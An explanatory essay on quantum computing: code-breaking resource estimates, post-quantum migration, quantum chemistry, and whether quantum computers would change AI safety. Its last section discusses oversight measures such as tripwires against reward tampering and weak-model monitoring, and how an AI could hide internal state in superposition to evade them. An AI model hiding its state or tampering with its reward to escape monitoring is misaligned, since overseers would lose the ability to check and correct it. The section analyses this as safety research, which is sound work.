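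The main doubt about the cat-qubit design concerns bit flips, in which a 0 turns into a 1 or the reverse. The design corrects only the other basic error, the phase flip, which changes the sign of an amplitude. The attack on RSA-2048 works as described only if an idle qubit lasts about a hundred years between bit flips. The longest time anyone has measured while keeping full quantum control is about 22 seconds, on a single qubit. The bit-flip time would have to increase more than a hundred-million-fold, and Pappalardo and colleagues concede that it may not, because in current experiments it stops growing for reasons nobody has established. With extra error correction, a bit-flip time of about an hour would be enough. They roughly estimate that this version would need 45,000 qubits, but some of its components have yet to be designed.

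Each company assumes that its own kind of hardware will improve as its design requires, so the most alarming figures from different rows do not describe a single machine that could break RSA in minutes with 10,000 qubits. The 2025 and 2026 rows agree closely on the number of logical qubits needed, between 1,200 and 1,450 for either kind of key. Most of the difference between a million physical qubits and ten thousand comes from disagreement about how many physical qubits engineers will need to protect each logical qubit.

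### How far today's machines have to go

The largest error-corrected demonstrations fall well short of every requirement for an attack. The Harvard-led experiment used 448 atoms. IBM's calculation used 70 logical qubits and ran only 468 T gates, which are hard to protect from errors. A Toffoli gate requires at least four T gates in most designs, so the elliptic-curve attack would need about 600,000 times as many T gates as IBM ran. Researchers have trapped 6,100 atoms in a single array, most of the number needed for Cain and colleagues' smallest machine, but they have not yet computed with them.

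The gap in reliability is wider still. Quantinuum's record is about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of memory, while Gidney aims for one error in a million billion rounds, a rate five billion times lower. But if each increase in the size of Quantinuum's code continued to cut errors twelvefold, nine more increases would close the gap. The arrival date depends more on whether this trend continues in machines with thousands of qubits, and during computation as well as storage, than on any current qubit count.

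This is also why progress may be hard to see from outside. Very little works until engineers have solved error correction and learned to scale the machines up. Babbush and colleagues think that if engineers do both before anyone breaks a 32-bit key, a 256-bit key could follow soon afterwards, without years of warning as machines break steadily longer keys. Companies and governments may also stop publishing their best results. The researchers suggest that the first sign of a capable machine might be stolen cryptocurrency.

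Pappalardo and colleagues propose attacking 512-bit Diffie–Hellman as a better test than breaking very small keys. Ordinary computers can already break it, but a quantum attack would need every component of the attack on RSA-2048. They estimate that it would take 21 minutes and require 6,656 cat qubits with a bit-flip time of two months instead of a century. Success would show that the whole method works. By their estimates, the machine would be nearly a third of the size of one that could break RSA-2048, so a successful test would leave some time to react, but probably not enough to replace the world's encryption from scratch.

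### Forecasts and sceptics

In *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (2020), Jaime Sevilla and Jess Riedel extrapolated trends in the number and quality of superconducting qubits. They estimated a less than 5% chance that a machine able to factor RSA-2048 would exist before 2039, and a less than 5% chance of a proof of concept of fault-tolerant computing with superconducting hardware before 2026. They described their assumptions as generally optimistic, since they expected exponential progress to continue.

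Parts of Sevilla and Riedel's forecast have held up better than others. Bennink and colleagues date the first tiny fault-tolerant computations to 2024 and 2025, although not all of the leading experiments used superconducting qubits. A larger problem is that the forecast projected hardware progress while the number of qubits needed for the attack was also falling. If qubit counts double every two years, a twentyfold cut in the number required brings the date forward by almost nine years. The method remains useful, but anyone repeating it today would have to start from a much lower qubit requirement and allow for further cuts.

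The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that studies financial risk, regularly surveys quantum specialists. In its 2024 survey, 32 specialists gave an average chance of 19% to 34% that a machine able to break RSA-2048 within a day would exist by 2034. The average is a range because they answered in bands of probability, which the institute had to interpret. Many respondents to such surveys work on quantum computers and may be too optimistic about them, but these specialists answered before the 2025 and 2026 estimates appeared. Gidney wrote in 2025 that he did not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but that he did not want security to depend on slow progress.

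Some critics think no such machine will ever work. Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that noise sets a limit that engineering cannot remove. In his view, noisy quantum devices without error correction have very little computing power. He argues that producing qubits good enough for error correction would take a more powerful device than that, so the error rate will stop falling before error correction becomes possible. He also expects errors in large systems to be correlated, which can defeat codes that handle independent errors well.

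Recent experiments by Google and Quantinuum count against Kalai's view. Both demonstrated logical qubits that became more reliable as they grew, which he expected noise to prevent. The results don't entirely refute him, since both experiments were small tests of memory and Google could not explain some of the errors it saw. A limit that appeared only in machines with thousands of qubits would still fit the data. But anyone defending his view now has to explain why error correction works at a hundred qubits and then fails, and nobody has found a physical law that would cause this.

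Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus made a different criticism in 2025, in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer, an Abacus, and a Dog*. They showed that published factoring records relied on numbers with special structure or on work done beforehand that gave away most of the answer. They were right about the records, which are almost useless for measuring progress. But if Babbush and colleagues are right about error correction, we would expect to see no genuine factoring records until shortly before large keys are broken.

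A capable quantum computer in the 2030s seems a serious possibility, though not a certainty. An organisation that protects long-lived secrets should probably act even if it thinks the chance is only one in ten, because it cannot take back data that someone has already copied.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo who co-wrote the Global Risk Institute's surveys, proposed a simple test of whether an organisation has enough time to replace its encryption. Let x be the number of years its data must stay secret, y the number of years the replacement will take, and z the number of years until an attacker has a quantum computer that can break the current encryption. If x + y > z, the organisation is already late.

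Suppose that in 2026 a hospital must keep its records secret for 25 years, needs five years to replace its encryption, and expects a capable machine in 12 years. Then x + y is 30, far more than 12. A record sent in 2026 should stay secret until 2051, but anyone who copies it then could read it from 2038. Records sent in 2031, just before the new encryption is in place, would be exposed for 18 years. Finishing a year sooner would protect a year's worth of records, but not those already copied. All the hospital's records would stay safe only if no attacker had a capable machine before 2056, so even a fairly sceptical forecast would not change its decision.

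Messages sent today are exposed only if x alone is greater than z, although the test is often summarised as showing that data is "already exposed". For example, a company whose secrets last ten years fails the test if migration takes five years and the machine arrives in 12, as before, because the sum of x and y is 15. Yet a message it sends today will be harmless by 2036, two years before the machine arrives. The messages at risk are those it sends between 2028 and 2031, while it is still using the old encryption.

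The inequality also assumes that somebody is recording the data and will think it worth decrypting. For signatures, x usually matters little, and the migration only has to finish before the machine arrives. The exceptions are devices with a built-in key that nobody can change, as in some cars and industrial controllers. Their manufacturers have to consider whether the machine could arrive at any time during the device's life.

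### Standards, deadlines and adoption

Replacements for the vulnerable algorithms already exist. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an open competition for post-quantum cryptography in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA provides digital signatures. The security of both depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA, a slower signature scheme with larger signatures, relies only on hash functions. In March 2025 NIST also chose HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup in case someone finds a weakness in ML-KEM.

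Most government deadlines for replacing vulnerable encryption fall between 2030 and 2035. NIST's draft plan, which Gidney endorses, would discourage use of the vulnerable systems after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to have identified by 2028 what they need to replace, to switch the most important systems by 2031 and to finish by 2035. The European Union's roadmap calls for high-risk systems to switch by the end of 2030, and Australia's cyber agency wants the old methods out of use by then. In March 2026 Google set itself a 2029 target. A 2035 deadline leaves little margin if the more pessimistic specialists in the Global Risk Institute's survey are right, and no margin for secrets that must be kept for decades.

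Adoption has been fast where a few companies control the software at both ends of a connection. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic reaching its network used post-quantum key agreement. Most of those users only had to update their browsers. Many connections use a hybrid of an old method and a new one, so an attacker has to break both. Pappalardo and colleagues recommend hybrids for the transition. The migration began with key agreement because changing it protects against harvesting.

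Signatures are much further behind. When Cloudflare published its figures, no certificate authority that browsers trust by default was issuing certificates with post-quantum signatures. One reason is that the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420 bytes per signature, compared with 64 for an elliptic-curve signature, which matters when a web page needs several signatures before it can load. Another reason is that browser makers, certificate authorities, hardware suppliers and website owners all have to change, and few of them gain much by going first.

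Cryptocurrencies face both problems and have nobody in charge. Babbush and colleagues describe post-quantum cryptography as mature and name several blockchains that already rely on it or are testing it. Bitcoin's users would have to agree on a change, and earlier proposals to make the network carry more data divided them. Even if they agreed, coins whose owners have died or lost their keys would remain unprotected, because only the holder of a key can move its coins to a safer address.

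### A shortage of research or of deployment?

Most of the remaining work is deployment. Organisations have to find everything that uses the old methods, wait for suppliers to support the new ones, test these and replace equipment that they cannot update. More research on quantum algorithms would not help a hospital find out which of its scanners use RSA. Security engineers, software maintainers and procurement officers do the deployment work, and laws or contracts can speed it up.

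Better research can still make deployment more urgent, as the resource estimates did. Gidney's paper gave governments a firmer basis for their dates, and Google's 2026 estimate drew attention to elliptic-curve keys, which researchers had studied less. But the case for migrating no longer depends on small improvements, and a manager who has not acted on an estimate of a million qubits is unlikely to act on one of 800,000.

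The case for research on the new schemes themselves is stronger. People trust lattice problems mainly because many experts have looked for fast ways to solve them and found none, and such trust can be misplaced. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate that had survived years of scrutiny in NIST's competition, in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm that seemed to threaten lattice-based encryption, and other specialists took about a week to find the error. Few people could have checked it. If a working attack of that kind appeared after the migration, the world would have to migrate again, and ML-KEM, which relies on a lattice problem, already protects much of the web's traffic.

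Pappalardo and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should put as much effort into quantum attacks on the new schemes as they have put into Shor's algorithm, since the lack of a known attack is weak evidence of security if few people have looked for one. This is compatible with Google's view that the field is mature. Engineers can be right to deploy ML-KEM now, while mathematicians continue to test it, because RSA and elliptic curves have a known quantum weakness and ML-KEM does not. Useful work also remains on smaller signatures, for which NIST opened a further contest in 2022, and on replacements for the more elaborate cryptography that some blockchains use for privacy.

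This research is needed, but it is narrow and mainly requires cryptographers and mathematicians rather than physicists who build better qubits. Someone who could work on AI safety but wants to protect encryption instead would therefore do best to study attacks on the new schemes or work on the migration.

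## What quantum simulation could add, for good and ill

Quantum computers might do the most good through quantum simulation, which means calculating how molecules and materials behave. This is most of what governments and researchers would give up if they neglected quantum computing. In *Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification*, Low, King and colleagues (2025) name accurate simulation of electrons as one of the primary reasons to build a quantum computer.

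### Why electrons are hard to simulate

A molecule's properties depend largely on how its electrons occupy orbitals, each of which holds at most two. Electrons repel one another, so a computer cannot work out where one goes without considering the rest. An exact description needs an amplitude for every possible arrangement, and the number of arrangements grows exponentially with the number of orbitals.

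In most molecules, one arrangement of electrons dominates, so a chemist can treat each electron as moving through the average charge of the others and then add corrections. Ordinary computers do these calculations well. The approach becomes less reliable when electrons interact so strongly that many arrangements have almost the same energy, as often happens in clusters of metal atoms with unpaired electrons.

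The standard example is FeMoco, the cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulphur and carbon atoms that the enzyme nitrogenase uses to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Factories make ammonia for fertiliser at high temperature and pressure, and understanding how the enzyme works without them might help chemists design a better catalyst. The larger of the two usual models of FeMoco has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, which can be arranged in about 4 × 10³⁵ ways when the number of electrons of each spin is fixed.

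Most of the possible electron arrangements hardly matter, but it is difficult to know in advance which do. In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 35 patterns of up and down spins on the iron atoms. Each pattern allows 18 ways to distribute the charge and 125 ways to place the accompanying electrons, which makes 78,750 plausible starting points. Density functional theory, the method most chemists use, takes relatively little computation. It works from the overall density of electrons, and its results for FeMoco depend heavily on which version the chemist picks.

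### What a quantum computer would calculate instead

A quantum computer needs one qubit for each place an electron can occupy, with 1 meaning the place is full and 0 meaning it is empty. Each orbital has two places, so 152 qubits can hold a superposition of every arrangement in the larger model. Nobody can read out the amplitudes of all those arrangements, so the program extracts a single number, usually the ground-state energy, the lowest energy the electrons can have.

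The method, called phase estimation, starts from an approximate state that a chemist has computed on an ordinary computer. The quantum computer then applies operations that simulate how the electrons behave over time. In a state with a definite energy, the amplitudes keep their sizes but their phase turns like a clock hand, at a speed that depends on the energy. Extra qubits record how far it has turned after one step, two, four, eight and so on. A Fourier transform like the one in Shor's algorithm converts this record into a reading of the energy. Newer versions still measure a phase, but they replace the simulation of time with an operation that takes less computation.

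The probability that a run's reading is the ground-state energy equals the squared overlap between the starting state and the true ground state, which measures how alike the two are. A chemist should expect to need about four runs if the squared overlap is 25%, but the method is useless if it is one in a billion.

Chemists usually want energies to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole, which they call chemical accuracy. An error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes its predicted speed about fivefold at room temperature. For FeMoco, chemical accuracy means getting the total energy right to about one part in 14 million.

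### The estimates for FeMoco

The first estimate, in 2017, was about 50 trillion Toffoli gates for a smaller model of FeMoco with 54 orbitals. *Qubitization of Arbitrary Basis Quantum Chemistry Leveraging Sparsity and Low Rank Factorization* (2019) estimated that preparing the special states these gates consume would alone occupy four million qubits for over a decade. By 2025 Low and colleagues had brought the count down to 341 million gates, about 150,000 times fewer. Earlier researchers had already reduced it by switching to an operation that needs fewer gates and by compressing the description of the electrons' repulsion. As further compression helped less, Low and colleagues added spectrum amplification, in which the machine works with a kind of square root of the energy. The square root of a small fraction is much larger than the fraction, so a coarser reading, which takes fewer gates,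 is enough.

Since then, most of the reductions in estimated computing resources have come from error correction and hardware. *A Denser Planar Surface Code* (Low, Huggins and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to pack logical qubits more tightly on a superconducting chip. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues, 2026) uses the same type of hardware as the lowest estimate for breaking RSA. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) estimates the resources needed on trapped ions.

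| Estimate | Model | Physical qubits | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and colleagues (2025) | 54 orbitals | 3.2 million, superconducting | 2.7 hours |
| Low and colleagues (2025) | 76 orbitals | 4.5 million, superconducting | 8.6 hours |
| Low and colleagues (2026), smallest machine | 54 orbitals | 89,000, superconducting | Under a month |
| Low and colleagues (2026), faster machine | 54 orbitals | 1.1 million, superconducting | 1.1 hours |
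| Kroell and colleagues (2026) | 54 orbitals | 6,808 cat qubits | 23.6 hours |
| Kroell and colleagues (2026) | 76 orbitals | 7,462 cat qubits | 3.3 days |
| Koh and colleagues (2026) | 76 orbitals | 6.1 to 15.7 million trapped ions | 1.4 days |

Like the RSA estimate, the cat-qubit figures rest on the doubtful assumption that bit flips almost never happen. They require a bit-flip rate of about one in 10¹⁶, or roughly one flip per qubit every three centuries if each microsecond cycle carries that risk. Kroell and colleagues estimate that with an extra layer of protection, each qubit could flip about once a day, but the smaller model would then need about 12,000 qubits.

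Simulating FeMoco and breaking encryption require quantum computers of about the same size. The 2025 algorithm uses 1,459 logical qubits for the larger model, about as many as an attack on RSA-2048. It needs a billion Toffoli gates, which is fewer than the RSA attack but over ten times as many as an attack on an elliptic-curve key. Whoever builds a computer for this kind of chemistry will therefore probably be able to break elliptic-curve keys too. Nobody can count on getting the chemistry before the code-breaking, so the benefits of simulation give governments another reason to replace vulnerable encryption soon.

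A single ground-state energy also explains very little about fertiliser. Zhai and colleagues call it only the starting point for understanding how nitrogenase works. A chemist would need the energies of several shapes of the molecule at each intermediate step of the reaction, with the surrounding protein included. If that required a thousand runs of 23.6 hours each, the calculations would take 2.7 years.

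### The dispute over exponential advantage

Quantum computing's supporters long assumed that it would have an exponential advantage in chemistry, meaning that the resources needed to simulate a molecule would grow exponentially with its size on an ordinary computer but only as a fixed power of its size on a quantum one. In *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of this advantage in ground-state problems and did not find it for chemistry in general. Two of the co-authors, Ryan Babbush of Google and John Preskill of Caltech, are leading quantum-computing researchers.

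The doubt about an exponential quantum advantage in chemistry centres on the starting state. Phase estimation is fast only if somebody can prepare a state that already resembles the answer. But if a molecule's ground state is simple enough for that, an ordinary computer can often improve the same guess until it reaches the answer too. An exponential advantage needs molecules for which a good guess is easy to find but very hard for an ordinary computer to improve, and nobody has shown that such molecules are common. *What is a good use case for quantum computers?* (2025) accepts this conclusion and regards polynomial speedups as more realistic.

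A polynomial speedup can still be useful, but only for large enough problems. Suppose an ordinary computer needs N⁶ steps for a molecule of size N and a quantum computer needs N³, but each quantum step takes a million times as long. The quantum computer is then slower for every molecule smaller than N = 100, and many of the molecules chemists care about may be smaller than that.

*The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* (2025) replies that growth rates may be the wrong way to judge practical value. Some ordinary methods with favourable growth rates are impractical, including one that sceptics had relied on, which nobody has successfully applied to the electrons in a molecule. A large quantum computer could therefore help chemists learn things they cannot learn now, whether or not theorists find that its advantage is exponential. This is a fair reply to the theoretical argument, but the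 practical advantage has to be tested for each molecule against the best ordinary method, and the most famous molecule has since become a much weaker example.

In January 2025, *Faster quantum chemistry simulations on a quantum computer with improved tensor factorization* called conventional methods inadequate for FeMoco and the molecule a perfect candidate for quantum computers. A year later, Zhai and colleagues estimated the energy of the 76-orbital model to about chemical accuracy on ordinary computers. They realised that FeMoco's ground state is one fairly simple state among many with similar energies, rather than an intricate mixture of arrangements, so the task is mainly to rank these states. They screened the 78,750 starting points with a method that needed little computation, passed the best to more accurate methods, and finished with two different techniques whose estimates agreed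 to within about 0.6 kilocalories per mole.

Both techniques extrapolated to the final energy. There is no formal theory of the extrapolation error, and the best strict upper bound is almost nine kilocalories per mole above the estimate. The main calculations behind the extrapolation would take 46 seconds on the Frontier supercomputer in an idealised full-speed run. Reaching chemical accuracy without extrapolating would take 22.9 hours, compared with 8.6 hours in the 2025 quantum estimate.

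The cost comparison also depends on whether the extrapolation can be trusted. Koh and colleagues assume that an ordinary processor core costs about 4 cents per hour and the quantum computer $7,000 per hour. At those prices, the extrapolated calculation on an ordinary computer costs about $114,000, the quantum calculation about $232,000, and the ordinary calculation without extrapolation about $168 million. On these assumptions, an ordinary computer is the cheaper choice for a chemist who trusts the extrapolation, but a quantum computer is far cheaper for a direct calculation. However, the $7,000 figure comes from the rental price of an existing 36-qubit machine, and a machine with millions of qubits will probably cost more.

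Ordinary computers were cheaper for the other six systems that Koh and colleagues priced, which include a model of a drug-metabolising enzyme and a catalyst for converting carbon dioxide. In the closest case, the quantum computer would have to cost less than $1,388 an hour to be cheaper. They also found that some published energies for the enzyme were wrong, the worst by about 20 times chemical accuracy, because a respected method had settled on the wrong state and appeared to have finished. An independent quantum check would have been valuable, although an independent calculation on an ordinary computer was enough to expose the error.

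*Towards Quantum Advantage in Chemistry* (2025) reports that an algorithm designed for quantum computers, run on ordinary processors, predicted the properties of light-emitting metal compounds more accurately than leading conventional methods. It concludes that ordinary computers can handle simulations of such compounds that would require up to about 200 logical qubits on a quantum computer. Kroell and colleagues, who work for a company that builds quantum computers, now treat FeMoco as a benchmark for comparing designs rather than as a demonstration of quantum advantage.

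The theoretical case for quantum simulation is better for dynamics, or how electrons behave over time (for example, after a molecule absorbs light), than for ground states. Computer scientists generally believe that no ordinary computer can simulate dynamics efficiently in every case, according to *Quantum Computing Beyond Ground State Electronic Structure* (2025). *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) explains that ground states are easier for ordinary methods, partly because those of real systems are often only weakly entangled. But companies have spent years looking for uses of ground-state energies, and it is less clear which problems in dynamics are hard and valuable enough to justify a quantum computer.

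### AI as a competitor

Quantum computers will also have to compete with AI. One approach uses a neural network to represent the electrons' state. The network takes an arrangement of electrons and returns an amplitude, and training adjusts it to lower the energy of the state it represents. *Transformer-Based Neural Networks Backflow for Strongly Correlated Electronic Structure* (2025) applies a network called QiankunNet to iron–sulphur clusters, which pose the same difficulty as FeMoco on a smaller scale. Koh and colleagues cite a later calculation on FeMoco itself that combined QiankunNet with random sampling and took 1.75 hours on 1,280 supercomputer nodes.

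A neural network can reach a low energy without finding the right state. In *Spin-adapted neural network backflow for symmetry-preserving simulations of strongly correlated electrons* (2026), a standard network reached a low energy for FeMoco but got the pattern of spins wrong. Building the correct spin symmetry into the network fixed much of this error. Chemists who want to use such results will need independent checks, which a quantum computer might one day provide.

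Other AI methods don't model electrons at all. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins from patterns in known structures, and the company used its GNoME model to find about 380,000 new crystals predicted to be stable. Force fields trained on earlier calculations predict the forces between atoms and can simulate thousands of atoms at once. Chemists already use these tools for drugs, batteries and catalysts, the same applications that quantum companies advertise.

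Such models are limited by the quality of their training data, which for materials comes mostly from density functional theory. They are likely to be least reliable where electrons interact strongly, and accurate results from quantum computers could help correct them. But a quantum computer that takes a day to calculate one energy would produce 365 examples a year, while large force fields are trained on millions, so the examples would have to be very well chosen.

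Quantum computing and AI can also work together. In *Transformer refined quantum sampling for strongly correlated electronic structure* (2026), quantum hardware suggests which arrangements of electrons are important, and an AI model, QiankunNet, removes the noise and fills in what is missing. The AI part took about 7,200 graphics-processor hours for the larger of two clusters. Combining them gives today's noisy quantum machines a use, but makes it hard to tell how much the quantum hardware contributes.

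### Weapons and other dangers

Better simulation could also help people who want to cause harm. Huber suggested that quantum computers might make it easier to design chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, since methods for predicting useful substances can also predict dangerous ones. He said he had no expertise in this area and that the connection to the worst cases, such as engineered pandemics, was still unclear.

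The computational chemist who answered him doubted there would be any effect in the near future, and Huber agreed. The chemist pointed out that ordinary computers already run good approximations for many compounds, and that a quantum computer would add better ones that somebody would still have to check by experiment. Predicting what a substance does to a person would also require a model of the human body, which is a very different problem from modelling a molecule.

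This reply also weakens the case for the benefits, because if laboratory work slows weapons development, it slows drug development too. The parallel is inexact because drugs have to pass safety trials that an attacker would ignore. Still, anyone who expects quantum simulation to transform medicine within a few years cannot consistently dismiss its misuse by saying that experiments take time.

Jaime Sevilla reached a similar view in a report he shared on the EA Forum. After consulting two biosecurity specialists, Jassi Pannu and Gregory Lewis, he thought that biological design has no single bottleneck for quantum computers to remove. Lewis compared the situation to that of the human genome, which biologists could read in full long before they could do much with it. Sevilla very tentatively guessed that quantum computing would not significantly increase biological risk. If anything, he thought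 it might slightly help those preparing for outbreaks, but less than better oversight or stockpiles of medicines would.

He also considered atomically precise manufacturing, a hypothetical technology for building objects with every atom in its intended place. It could make many goods very cheap, but also make new weapons easy to mass-produce. Eric Drexler, who originated the idea, told Sevilla that better simulation would make little practical difference, even though one possible route to the technology is designing suitable proteins, which quantum simulation might seem to help with. The parts behave as ordinary mechanical objects, existing methods predict their energies well enough, and engineers would choose stiff, stable designs that tolerate small errors.

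Sevilla spent about a day on each of these subjects and warned that another hundred hours could change some of his conclusions. His finding on manufacturing rests on one short conversation with a strong advocate of the technology. His finding on biology is more reliable because it does not depend on how fast quantum computers turn out to be. He wrote before AlphaFold 2 appeared, and researchers now design proteins with AI on ordinary hardware. A specialist worried about the misuse of biological design therefore has much more reason to study those AI tools than quantum computers.

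### Evidence and expectation

The case for quantum computing in chemistry rests almost entirely on undemonstrated advantages. Theorists have proved that phase estimation works efficiently if the starting state is good, but not that classical methods must fail on the molecules chemists care about. FeMoco, for example, was supposed to be impossible for classical methods, but that view changed quickly. *Neutral atom quantum computing for materials science and quantum chemistry* (2026) estimates that demanding applications would need around 100,000 physical qubits and more than a million T gates, far beyond current devices.

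The rest is expectation, some of it more speculative than the rest. Quantum computers will probably be able to simulate some systems that ordinary computers can't, particularly how those systems change over time, if engineers can build them large enough. It is less certain that those systems will include a valuable drug, battery or catalyst, or that the difficulty of simulation, rather than of laboratory work, is what delays such products. New scientific instruments have often proved most useful for purposes their builders did not foresee, which is a good reason to keep some researchers working on quantum computers.

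Neglecting the field would mostly delay these benefits, since later researchers could still use the same physics. A five-year delay would mean losing five years of benefits, which could be a lot if quantum simulation leads to a better way of making fertiliser. But a donor whose main aim is better fertiliser currently has more reason to fund ordinary calculations like those of Zhai and colleagues, and experiments on nitrogenase, than to fund more qubits.

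## Whether quantum computing would change AI or the work of making it safe

If quantum computers made AI systems far more capable, anyone worried about AI would have to follow quantum computing closely. If they made AI systems much easier to check, building quantum computers would partly count as safety work. In either case, researchers would have less of a choice to make between the two fields. *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research* (Sevilla and Moreno, 2019) considered both possibilities. Jaime Sevilla, who later forecast the growth of quantum hardware with Jess Riedel, and Pablo Moreno, then a doctoral student in quantum computing, had disagreed about whether existing safety research would still be useful if advanced AI came to depend on quantum computers. They concluded that it would, and that safety researchers had little to gain from knowing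 quantum computing in depth. They called the paper exploratory and warned that they might have missed something important.

### The argument of 2019

Sevilla and Moreno reduce quantum computing to three rules of thumb:

1. Speedup: a quantum computer is at most exponentially faster than an ordinary one. Usually the gain is only quadratic, which means that it needs about the square root of the number of steps.
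2. Obfuscation: nobody can efficiently read a quantum computer's state while it is running. Because measurement disturbs the state, a full description takes many runs of the computation, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of qubits.
3. Isolation: a quantum computer cannot affect the outside world without losing at least part of its superposition.

Sevilla and Moreno then argue that safety researchers lacked an agreed statement of their whole problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the right aims, although by 2019 they had formalised parts of it. Work on a hard problem in computer science usually starts with a precise statement of the problem, followed by a solution in theory, then a program too slow to use, and finally a practical one. Computer chess went through these stages between Claude Shannon's paper of 1950 and the defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997. Quantum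 algorithms speed up the solution of problems already stated precisely, and Sevilla and Moreno knew of no case in which quantum computing had supplied the statement.

Sevilla and Moreno therefore expected quantum computing to produce a compute overhang, a sudden supply of computing power that lets known methods run much faster. They did not expect it to produce new kinds of algorithm for building or controlling AI. Safety researchers would need it only at a late stage, to make a safe method efficient enough to compete with unsafe ones. It would also give AI developers few new ideas, but it might let them run methods that had been too slow. They thought this could be dangerous, because a developer with computing power to spare may search blindly for a system that works instead of designing one that people understand.

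The rule about obfuscation seems more threatening, because a safety researcher who can't see inside a system loses a major source of evidence. To judge how much this matters, Sevilla and Moreno divide safety strategies into incentive design, which means building a system so that it has reason to pursue good aims, and active oversight, which means watching a system that may or may not be safe and stepping in when something looks wrong. They argue that incentive design does not depend on whether a system runs on quantum hardware, just as it does not depend on whether the system runs on graphics chips or ordinary processors. They reviewed three research programmes of the time, found that most of the work was incentive design, and concluded that the difficulty of measuring quantum states did not undermine any of its main assumptions.

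A quantum computer might give an AI system exponentially more computing power than its designers had planned for. Sevilla and Moreno reply that a design that is safe only without such power was never really safe. That may be true, but many practical safety measures would fail this test. Baker and colleagues, for example, used a weaker model to monitor a stronger one's reasoning, which is useful only while the gap between the two is not too wide. The argument's conclusion therefore depends more on the speedup being small than on safety methods withstanding a large one.

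### Four possible exceptions

Sevilla and Moreno identify four areas of active oversight in which quantum effects might matter. Tripwires raise an alarm if a system tries to tamper with how it is rewarded. A tripwire that relies on the system's internal state would work less well if part of that state were in superposition. A system could hide information on an ordinary computer too, but unexplained encryption would look suspicious, whereas an unreadable quantum system would have an innocent explanation. They also suggest building the alarm into the quantum computation.

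Two of the other ideas assume that the overseer has a quantum computer and the AI system does not. The overseer could base part of the system's reward on calculations that the system cannot reproduce, which would make the reward harder to manipulate, an approach safety researchers call adversarial blinding. The overseer could also use the extra speed for informed oversight, the problem of checking the work of a more capable system. Both ideas fail if the system gets access to a quantum computer, which Sevilla and Moreno doubt anyone could reliably prevent.

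The last possibility is to detect unwanted side effects by checking for a loss of superposition, which occurs when a quantum computer affects the outside world. But checking also destroys superposition, so the overseer could not tell whether the system's action or the check had caused the loss. The need for isolation would not keep a quantum AI system safely contained either, because the system could act on the world at any time by giving up part of its superposition.

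### Readers' objections

The paper drew several objections on online discussion forums. One reader cared little about oversight that inspects the state of a computer, and thought the important question was how quantum computers would change machine learning. This reader thought the relevant method was quantum annealing, in which a machine settles gradually into a low-energy state that represents a good answer, and that it might greatly speed up optimisation problems of a few hundred to a few thousand bits. A respondent replied that annealing is essentially an extension of Grover's algorithm and has the same limits. The respondent agreed that extra speed was the most plausible way for quantum computing to affect AI safety, but expected it to change when advanced AI arrives rather than what safety researchers should assume about it.

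Another reader suggested that knowing about quantum computing could help people forecast which kinds of AI will dominate, and so decide which safety research to prioritize. The authors partly accepted this and saw some value in an informal study of which AI methods a quantum computer could speed up. They thought a larger effort would make sense only if quantum computers were likely to arrive before transformative AI and to be a core part of it.

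A third reader proposed using a quantum computer to predict what share of a large group of similar AI agents would take a given action, so that a regulator could intervene before too many did so. Known quantum methods would give at most a quadratic speedup. Estimating the share to within about one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 trial runs on an ordinary computer and perhaps a hundred on a quantum one. Since 10,000 runs are easy to divide among ordinary processors, the regulator would not need a quantum computer.

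### How much faster a quantum search would be

Grover's algorithm searches N items in about √N steps instead of about N, a speedup by a factor of √N. It seems relevant to AI because people can describe many tasks as searches, such as finding a good move, design or set of neural network weights. But the speedup shrinks when many machines share a search, and AI developers split large jobs among many processors. Zalka (1997), in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, proved that quantum computers cannot share a search any better than by each searching its own part of the list. With P machines, each has N/P items to search, which takes about N/P steps on an ordinary computer and √(N/P) on a quantum one, so the speedup falls to a factor of √(N/P).

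Suppose there are a trillion items (N = 10¹²). A single quantum computer needs a million steps where an ordinary one needs a trillion, a millionfold advantage. With a million machines of each kind (P = 10⁶), each quantum computer needs a thousand steps and each ordinary one a million, so the advantage is only a thousandfold.

Quantum steps are also far slower. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, estimated that an error-corrected superconducting machine would take about 170 microseconds for a Toffoli gate. They assumed that each step of a useful search needs at least 100 such gates, or 17 milliseconds, and that an ordinary processor could do the same work in 33 nanoseconds or less, which makes the quantum step about 515,000 times slower. This comparison favours the quantum computer, because it equates one Toffoli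 gate with a full cycle of an ordinary processor, and one cycle can do work that would take thousands of Toffoli gates.

At these speeds, the single quantum computer searches a trillion items in 4.7 hours and the single ordinary processor in 9.2. With a million of each, the quantum computers take 17 seconds and the ordinary processors 0.033 seconds, so the quantum computers take five hundred times as long even though they need a thousandth as many steps. A million error-corrected quantum computers would match a million processors only on a list of about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ items, and they would cost vastly more.

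A comparison of one quantum computer with many ordinary processors is more realistic. Babbush and colleagues calculated how long the quantum computer would have to run before it overtook them:

| Size of the quantum gain | Against 1 processor | Against 1,000 processors | Against 1 million processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2.4 hours | 100 days | 280 years |
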